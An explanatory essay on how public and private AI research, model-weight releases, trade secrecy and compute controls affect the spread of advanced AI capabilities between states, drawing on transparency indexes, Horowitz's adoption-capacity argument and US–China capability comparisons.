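# Public and private AI research: how openness affects the spread of advanced capabilities between states

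## What AI research produces and who does it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research develops computer systems to do mental work that people would otherwise do, such as translating, writing software, proving theorems or finding security flaws in a network. Companies now do most of the advanced research and universities do less, but both have long published their results. By contrast, nuclear weapons and much of modern cryptography began in government programmes that withheld almost everything from outsiders. A state that wants to keep an advanced AI capability from its rivals is in an awkward position because it does not own most of the research or decide most of what the researchers share.

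Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others. When the technology is dangerous and other states want to keep it from the recipient, its spread is usually called proliferation, a term from nuclear policy. Both words fit AI because AI is dual use, meaning it has civilian and military applications. For example, a system that finds bugs for a programmer to fix will also find bugs for an intruder. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the result as a public problem in private hands. The capabilities that bring the benefits also bring the national security risks, and much of the expertise for judging those risks is inside companies.

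### What a capability consists of

The central product of AI research is the model. A developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers, feeds it a vast quantity of text, images or code, and has computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the network predicts that material well. Further training then shapes it for particular kinds of work. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so no model keeps the label for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

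Developers let other people use their models in two main ways. They can host a model and give users access over the internet while keeping the weights, or they can let anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The second kind is called an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and methods. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that a model consists of several layers (code, documentation, data and weights) and that a developer can release some and withhold others, so there are many degrees of openness.

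Policy writing often reduces the ingredients of AI to data, algorithms and compute, which Ben Buchanan, a US scholar of technology and security, named the "AI Triad". He argued that compute gave the United States its most durable advantage, since advanced chips come from few places and a government can restrict their export. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute is a poor proxy for capability and that governments which base policy on it will miss things. The triad is also poorly suited to analysing what a rival can copy, because "algorithms" covers published ideas, working code and engineers' know-how, which spread in quite different ways. It also leaves out the weights, which a developer uses all the other ingredients to produce.

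A longer list is more useful here:

| Part of a capability | Can a rival copy it at almost no cost? | Can the owner recall it after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Yes, by reading | No |
| Code | Yes, given the files | No |
| Unwritten know-how | No, it passes slowly between people | No |
| Data | Yes, if public; private collections take a licence, a leak or a theft | No |
| Weights | Yes, once they leave the developer's machines | No |
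| Compute | No | Only if rented; exported chips stay abroad |
| Skilled people | No, a rival must hire or train them | No |
| Hosted access to a model | Users get the answers, not the weights | Yes |

Ideas spread faster than the other things AI research produces. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and competitors everywhere built on it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, more than double the number in 2013. Code would spread as easily if developers released it, but they often withhold the most important code. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code and four had open-source training code.

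Training data is partly public and partly private. The largest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and much of that text comes from the public web, where a rival can collect it too. As the public supply runs short, companies have turned to private sources. In May 2025, for instance, Amazon agreed to license content from the *New York Times* for training. A rival cannot scrape a hospital's records or a firm's internal archive, though a stolen copy would be as useful as the original.

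The gap between the cost of making and the cost of copying is widest for model weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes weights, like data, as non-rival, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Their owner can exclude others only until the weights leak. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary desktop hard drive, so a second copy costs little.

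Running the model takes more hardware, since just holding 2.8 terabytes in working memory requires 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. Any government could buy that many, so a state that obtains the weights can use them. To serve millions of users or train a successor, it would also need large data centres and skilled staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and attributes almost all the value of weights to their combination with compute, data and expertise. That seems too strong for a state with one narrow purpose, such as breaking into a particular network, because such a state may need only a modest cluster and a few competent operators.

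Released weights also cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a hosted model's, and can run open-weight models without being monitored. A leak has the same effect as a release. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers, appeared on the open internet.

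*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, argues that governments still have some control over models whose weights are public. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban would bind all of those companies and push an outlawed model out of ordinary business. The commentary sees the real enforcement problem as facilities and companies outside US jurisdiction. A ban is therefore a reasonable answer to domestic crime but does little to prevent proliferation between states, because rival governments are always outside that jurisdiction.

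Know-how is hard to record in a file. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on how organisations share knowledge, lists what usually goes unrecorded, including the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures and informal rules of thumb. In an AI laboratory, that might mean knowing which mixtures of data did not work, or what to try when a training run goes wrong halfway through. A rival cannot download this knowledge, but it can hire the people who have it. Non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law may stop a researcher from passing on a specific secret but, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, they do not stop the researcher from taking general methods and insight to the next job. The article also reports that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate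 degrees in China.

Where those people choose to work therefore matters a good deal. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year.

Compute is the one part that is a physical object. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and very few companies can build the factories needed to make more. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures this dependence with a standard concentration index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market split equally among ten suppliers scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The use of AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing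 1,410. Further up the chain, memory chips score 4,174, chip packaging 8,100, and gallium, a metal used in electronics, 9,804. Lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, scores the maximum of 10,000. Buyers thus have the most choice of company when it comes to models, but their choice of country is much narrower. Grouped by country, the model layer scores above 5,000, roughly what an even split between two countries would give.

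A government can block future shipments of chips, but it cannot recover those already in a foreign data centre. Hosted access to AI models is easier to withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no copies of the models to use instead.

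### From defence grants to company money

AI research was private at first, but not for long. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the field to two papers on computer chess that Claude Shannon wrote at Bell Laboratories in 1950, and to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which was funded by $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation and by salaries from companies such as IBM. By then, the US Air Force had already paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many regard as the first successful AI program.

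In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, now DARPA, opened an office for information processing, and AI research grew from small projects into a field. DARPA provided most US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, at first concentrating it on a few centres, chiefly the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the office, justified the spending by the military's need for better command-and-control systems. But for the first 10 to 15 years researchers could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications, and much of it also served as graduate education.

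Deep learning, which trains large networks on large quantities of data, moved AI research into companies because they had data generated by their customers and could buy the compute. MIT's Sloan School of Management reports that about 70 percent of people with a PhD in AI now go into private industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier. It also reports that industry's models are on average 29 times larger than academia's, and that industry produces the largest models of any given year 96 percent of the time.

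According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, while academia alone produced one and collaborations between the two produced five. The count uses a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, choosing models that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations. The list is incomplete and would miss any model a government built in secret, but no plausible correction would put universities back in the lead.

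Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI worldwide at $344.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. American companies received $285.9 billion of it and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. That ratio overstates the American lead because it leaves out Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI also finds that US federal AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put about fourteen times as much into American companies in 2025 alone. Both figures are inexact measures of research funding, because private investment also covers AI companies' other spending and the federal total comes from public records, which omit classified work.

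Egan and colleagues contrast this with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led, and with the early internet, which grew out of DARPA research. DARPA also funded AI for decades, but Egan and colleagues' claim concerns the deep learning era, and it holds for that period. They estimate that the United States houses 74.4 percent of the world's AI compute and that private companies own almost 94 percent of the American share.

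### Who is at work in December 2026

A small number of companies in the United States and China build the frontier models. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other developer, followed by Google with 12, the Chinese company Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with seven and xAI, now part of SpaceX, with five. Other large developers include Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Z.ai in China. American developers released 50 notable models that year, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers, in third place, five.

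These developers depend on other companies for their computing hardware. Nvidia designs chips that provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, TSMC makes them, and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent them out. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub host the models and code that developers share. Universities still train the researchers and produce many of the papers. A few non-profits also build their own models, and the best known is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

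Governments seldom build frontier models, but they fund academic research, pay for supercomputers and buy AI for their armed forces. The Department of Defense accounted for 74 percent of US federal AI contract spending in 2024. China has 85 AI supercomputers that are wholly or partly public, and North America has 41. Governments also test what companies make. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project.

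The Manhattan Project's managers worked for the government that wanted the work kept secret, whereas the managers of today's AI laboratories answer to investors and customers, and their staff can resign and work for someone else. If a rival state can read the papers these laboratories publish, download the weights they release, hire the people they train and copy whatever leaks, it is unclear what their own government can still control.

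## Public or private, open or closed

"Public research" can mean research that the state pays for, or research that anyone may read. "Private" is just as slippery, since it can refer to a company's ownership or to confidentiality. Arguments about AI and national security tend to slide between the two meanings, as though state work were secret by nature and company work open. But governments publish a great deal and companies hide a great deal, so there are four combinations to keep apart:

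| Who runs the research | Outsiders can see the results | Outsiders cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| A government, or a university on public money | Grant-funded university work, such as Berkeley's research on RISC processors | Secret state programmes, such as the wartime atomic bomb project |
| A company | Companies that publish, such as Google with the transformer in 2017 | Companies that keep secrets, such as Anthropic with its unreleased "Model 2" |

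RISC, short for reduced instruction-set computing, is a way of designing processors around a small set of simple instructions. It moved from private to publicly funded research. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that IBM conceived the design in 1975, found no business use for it and set it aside. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley heard about it and spent years developing it with government money. RISC-based processors now run in practically every smartphone.

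Model 2 is a more recent, partial company secret. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were using the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks of many steps that a model carries out by itself). The company had no plans to release it. Without this disclosure, outsiders would have had little chance of knowing the model existed.

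A rival state cares mostly about whether research is open or closed, since its scientists can read a Berkeley paper as easily as a Google one. Whether the research is public or private matters more to the home government, because that determines how it can open or close the work. It can order its own laboratory to stop publishing, or write secrecy into a grant. With a company, it needs a law, a contract or the company's consent.

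### Cases that fit the table badly

Defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin belong to shareholders, but the US government pays for much of their military research, decides which results to classify and vets the engineers who see them. In terms of secrecy, that work belongs with the state programmes. Even the wartime atomic bomb project relied partly on a contractor, the University of California, which ran Los Alamos for the Army.

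An AI company that sells to the military is a different case, because it developed the product for everyone. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Under such a deal, the government classifies what its staff ask and what the model answers. The company keeps the weights and training methods as trade secrets, so the government may know less about how the model works than the company's junior engineers do.

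OpenAI's mathematical results of late 2026 are even harder to classify as open or closed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, released a batch of new results from what the company called an internal frontier model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and summarised its reasoning for only 10 of the families. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute. OpenAI estimated the compute, on average the equivalent of about three hours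 of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, but did not publish the model or give a date for releasing it.

The best-known results concern matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI that multiplies two grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n grids. In October OpenAI published methods that bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 2.25, and on 24 November it published a proof, partly formalised in Lean, that no exact method can have a lower exponent than 2.25. Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the company credits the papers to an unnamed internal model.

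The mathematics is about as open as research gets. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University read the long November preprint and found a result that OpenAI had not announced. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, one intermediate step bears on how many logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates, a question on which researchers had been stuck since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed, so the company may have published the result without knowing it.

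The release is partly open and partly closed. A foreign laboratory gets the theorems free. It also learns that a machine can prove them and roughly what each proof costs to produce, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to fund a similar effort. But OpenAI keeps the weights, the training data and the training method, so a rival does not learn how to build the model.

### Kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) lists several things a developer can be open about: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and the organisation's goals. It describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". Bostrom observed that even the most open laboratories of 2016 could have been more open, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices. Model weights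 now need a separate entry on the list because they have become one of the most expensive things a developer can give away.

Openness about science gives outsiders ideas, but they still have to make them work. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argued that papers and data are safer to share than code because the difficult tuning of settings makes it hard to reconstruct a working system from a paper. Sharing code removes some of that work, and sharing weights removes nearly all of it. Openness about capabilities reveals that something is possible but not how to do it. Krakovna also distinguished technical information from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines, which other governments may want for reasons other than copying. Bostrom thought openness about safety and goals was plausibly beneficial, but worried that open code and science could tighten a race.

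Access to the model itself comes in degrees. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels:

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though they may know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use successive versions as the developer releases them | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
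| Hosted | Type requests into a website or an app | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API (a channel for requests from other software) | Build the model into their own programs, and sometimes adjust it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines, without every component behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Inspect the training data, code and documentation as well | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

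The gradient is a good guide to who can use a model, but not to who can learn from it. Gopher is at the closed end because DeepMind didn't release it, yet the company published a long paper on how it had trained the model. Staged release is a timetable that could end at any of the levels below it in the table. A system also doesn't always stay at the level its developer chose. The weights of Stability AI's image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company began hosting it. Researchers at EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models just by querying them.

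Making a model's weights downloadable is the step that matters most for proliferation, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also uses it to separate open models from closed ones. A state that wants to build the next model also needs the training data, code and methods, which many open-weight developers do not provide.

Openness about safety methods seems easy to justify, since even a nervous government should want its rivals' systems to be safe. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research while holding back findings on capabilities. But published findings can still be hard for others to check. In a pilot sample of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that only one met the study's standard for transparency, and none cited an independent replication,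 an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the estimate is very uncertain, but even its upper end puts independent checking at 28 percent of papers.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

A company and a government can both keep a document secret, but US federal law treats the two cases differently. Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and if it is worth money because others do not know it. The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls if officials expect its release to damage national security.

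| | Trade secret | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is secret | The company | Officials with the authority to classify |
| Who may see it | Anyone the company trusts, including foreign staff within export rules | People whom the government has investigated and cleared, normally citizens, and who need it for their work |
| Who enforces the secrecy | The company, by suing; prosecutors in cases of theft | Prosecutors, and agencies that can withdraw clearances |
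| What a leak costs the owner | Its lead over competitors, and legal protection once the secret is widely known | Damage to national security; the information stays formally classified |
| Does the government know the secret? | Often not | Yes |

Security clearance investigators ask about foreign relatives, debts and past conduct, and may interview neighbours. A company's hiring check is usually much lighter, and an AI laboratory that turned away everyone with family abroad would lose a good part of its staff. The penalty for stealing a trade secret for a foreign government is also lighter, at up to 15 years in a US prison, while giving that government defence secrets can bring a life sentence or the death penalty.

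The parties' incentives differ even more than the penalties. A rational company spends on secrecy until further protection would cost more than the lead it preserves is worth. If a leak helps a foreign army, the country bears the harm, and the company's accounts don't include it. A company can therefore protect its secrets well enough for its own interests but too little for the state's. Trade secret law also works best against competitors who have something to lose in the same courts, so a lawsuit in California would do little to deter an intelligence service.

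*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of 13 developers disclosed how they protect model weights against theft or unauthorised release. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had made a promise about weight security to the Biden administration, and found that 11 had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. These disclosures show that a company has a policy, but not whether the policy would stop a state from stealing the weights.

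An official has to decide to classify a document, so the government knows what it is protecting. A company can keep a trade secret without government approval, so it could have a model with serious military uses for months before any official heard of it. Until then, the state could neither use the capability nor help defend it.

### Why companies publish, and why the leaders now publish less

Companies gave away expensive research in large part to attract talent. Bostrom argued that researchers prefer employers who let them publish because papers show their skill to peers and future employers, and that this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers. According to Albergotti, technology companies spent a decade luring academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing.

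Reputation with customers and investors matters too, though it encourages some disclosures more than others. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and reported the results when they released the model. Good test scores help to sell a model, while a frank account of its dangers could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Business customers give developers a reason to disclose risks, since a company that builds a model into its own product also takes on the model's risks. That may be why the three most transparent developers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

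Economists also use the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise and use what others discover. A firm builds this capacity by doing original research. Bostrom counts it among the reasons for open research, although strictly it is a reason to do research rather than to publish it. But people who publish also get invited to conferences, referee other people's work and hear about new results early, so a laboratory that stopped publishing would probably lose some of this capacity.

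Some companies can benefit from sharing their research because they earn their money from something else. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore and profits even if every competitor copies the technique. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells chips that can run them. Meta sells advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models was not its business. A free model also lowers the price rivals can charge for theirs, and Chinese open-weight releases have the same effect.

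These motives are strong when the research is far from becoming a product, or when the company sells something else. Google was in that position in 2017, when it published the transformer and its business was advertising. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the published design, and its success changed the incentives for every company. By early 2024, according to Albergotti, employees at the top AI companies had been told to keep their achievements secret, and some had to stop publishing altogether. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the look he got implied that it would not.

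Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. The *Financial Times* reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published at all. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the *Financial Times* story: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Six months is short compared with state secrecy, but a frontier AI model can be surpassed in less time.

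If recruitment were still as strong a reason for openness as Bostrom thought, DeepMind's stricter publication rules should have made it harder to attract and keep staff. Fortune (2026) reports that its hiring position worsened at about the time the rules tightened, and researchers at the data firm Zeki suspect a connection. That connection is doubtful, because a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which holds back its own work on capabilities, and 14 percent went to OpenAI, which has also become secretive. People who cared most about publishing are unlikely to have chosen those two. Pay, shares and the chance to work on the strongest models look like better explanations, and if they are, secrecy now harms a leading laboratory's recruitment less than it once did.

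The companies give their own reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the index's 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose its training compute, arguing that the figure, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, would help competitors work out its methods. That argument has some force, since a rival can infer a method from details that look harmless individually. Wan and colleagues point to pending copyright suits against several developers as another motive for withholding information about training data.

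### How far openness has fallen

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of the trend. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 on what went into its main model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens after release. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, half as many as the year before, and Wan and colleagues compiled six more from public documents. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

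The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

That fall overstates the change. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and nine had stayed the same. The 2025 edition also scored four companies that the previous one had not (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and those four average about 22. Wan and colleagues give the change in score for eight of the companies in both editions, which fell by just under six points on average. Among these eight, IBM and Writer rose by 31 and 16 points, while OpenAI dropped from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

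Individual answers are firmer evidence than the totals. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used for training, but a year later it gave only the total chip-hours. It also published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's main model went from open-weight to closed.

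The 34 questions on inputs are the most relevant here, because they cover the data, compute and methods that another laboratory would want to copy. Many of the others concern things of no interest to a rival state, such as terms of use and privacy policies. The average score on the input questions was 9.2, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or fewer.

Developers that release their model weights may disclose little else. The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight others 35, but most of the difference is due to IBM, without which the open-weight average is 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the most influential open-weight developers of 2025, average 30. The company Writer, which does not release its weights, scored 72.

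Since then companies have begun to withhold entire models or some of their capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. On 24 November Axios published a broader account, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Its central claim, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is that the unreleased models at both companies are far more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* recounts that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today mentions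 a middle course of offering the models through business, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing their full capabilities to the public.

Anonymous employees' accounts don't establish how wide the gap is between released and unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can say. But the gap's existence is hard to doubt, since OpenAI credits hundreds of mathematical results to a model that nobody else can use, and an Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unreleased version of Claude. The employees say they worry about safety, not competition. Outsiders cannot easily tell which concern is behind a company's decision to withhold a model, because either would be a reason to do so.

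Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also does not secure the model against theft by another state, because the weights are still on machines that staff use every day and a thief needs only one copy.

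## Whether commercial research spreads military power faster

When companies lead a field of research, armies in many countries can buy or imitate the results, so a military advantage built on them may not last. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed this argument for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He presented it as one of two scenarios. In the other, military AI is hard to copy and the leaders stay ahead. Most objections to the argument come from that second scenario. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task such as recognising images or playing Go.

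### Horowitz's argument

It has four premises:

1. Companies and universities drive AI forward, and armed forces mostly do not.
2. Military uses of AI stay close to civilian ones. Much the same software can tag objects in holiday photos and in drone footage.
3. Rivals can imitate technology with a commercial base more easily than technology made only for armies, because companies spread it themselves and the prospect of profit attracts foreign competitors.
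4. The faster others can copy a technology, the less a country gains from having it first.

If all four hold, military AI spreads quickly and first-mover advantages are short-lived. Horowitz also thought the competition would be broad, and named Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore as countries whose companies could lead or follow closely.

Horowitz's historical evidence contrasts railways with stealth aircraft. Nineteenth-century armies used railways to mass troops, but demand for fast freight helped to create dense networks around the world, so no country could easily keep an advantage in them. Few countries can copy stealth, which is expensive, very complex and has no civilian market. Horowitz concedes that stealth is an outlier, harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. The contrast therefore exaggerates how much a commercial base matters.

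Horowitz also counts publishing as a reason for rapid spread, citing Google's public release of its machine-learning software TensorFlow in 2015. But a company can sell a product while keeping its design secret. The leading AI companies still sell to anyone they can, but they publish much less than they did in 2018. His argument now depends more on what a rival can learn from using a product than on what it can learn from published research.

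### What it costs an army to adopt a technology

The argument is based on Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, which he developed to explain how major military innovations spread. The theory considers how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. The financial cost is mostly for hardware and tends to be lower when the underlying technology is commercial. Organisational change is harder when the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task or threatens the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. High financial costs favour rich states, but difficult organisational change can hurt them because an established military has more to rearrange, and this may shift the balance of power.

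The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could strike on its own. Even after this was clearly the better use, other countries found it hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to be good at them.

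Trained AI software costs little to copy, so many armies may find it harder to reorganise around AI than to pay for it. The difficulty varies widely by use. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video automatically, was fairly easy to accept because it threatened nobody's career, whereas swarms of cheap drones would threaten many. Horowitz cites the US Navy as a warning because it funded a drone that refuels crewed aircraft rather than an armed one.

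### Where the premises are weak

Companies lead AI research, but their own country's armed forces do not automatically benefit. Horowitz noted that DeepMind refused to work with military organisations, and the Defense Department has since fallen out with Anthropic. A state could have the best laboratory and still get less military use from its models than a rival gets from slightly worse ones.

Horowitz himself doubted that the most important military uses would have civilian counterparts. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious commercial equivalent. Even image recognition needs extra protection in the field, where an enemy will try to jam, hack or fool it. A rival could copy such systems only by stealing them or working backwards from what it could observe. This objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2018, because a single general-purpose model can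 now write code, find security flaws and analyse documents for any customer, but it is still a good one for weapons and sensors.

Compute could also make imitation too expensive. Horowitz wrote that if most countries' companies could not afford the hardware, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. Compute has since become very expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. But as Horowitz also pointed out, running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, so a country that cannot afford to build a model may still be able to use one.

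Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, disagree with Horowitz and others who conclude that gaps will narrow. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, finds uses nearly everywhere and brings its full benefits only after people have changed many other things to suit it. They therefore expect AI's military effects to be broad and slow, with some indirect, such as more productive arms factories. An army needs civilian engineers, suppliers and infrastructure to exploit these effects, so a leading military with a strong industry behind it may pull further ahead.

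Ding and Dafoe's evidence is the electrification of armed forces in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Britain went on to use electricity much more fully. Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, which they take as a sign that general backwardness did not cause its lag in electrification. The comparison is clever but weak, because a poor country can concentrate its money on a few submarines but cannot electrify a whole army that way.

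Ding and Dafoe's theory is also less reassuring for the United States about China than about smaller rivals. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan describes a Chinese policy of building AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. If the theory is right, that effort could matter more to Chinese military power than having the best model.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

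China is the best test of the imitation premise because the United States has tried to hold it back by restricting its access to chips. Evaluators usually express China's lag as the time since American models passed the level of the best current Chinese model.

Comparing AI models requires a common scale, because different models are tested on different benchmarks and old benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and good results on harder benchmarks count for more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the statistics examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

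The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimates a model's chance of solving a task as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

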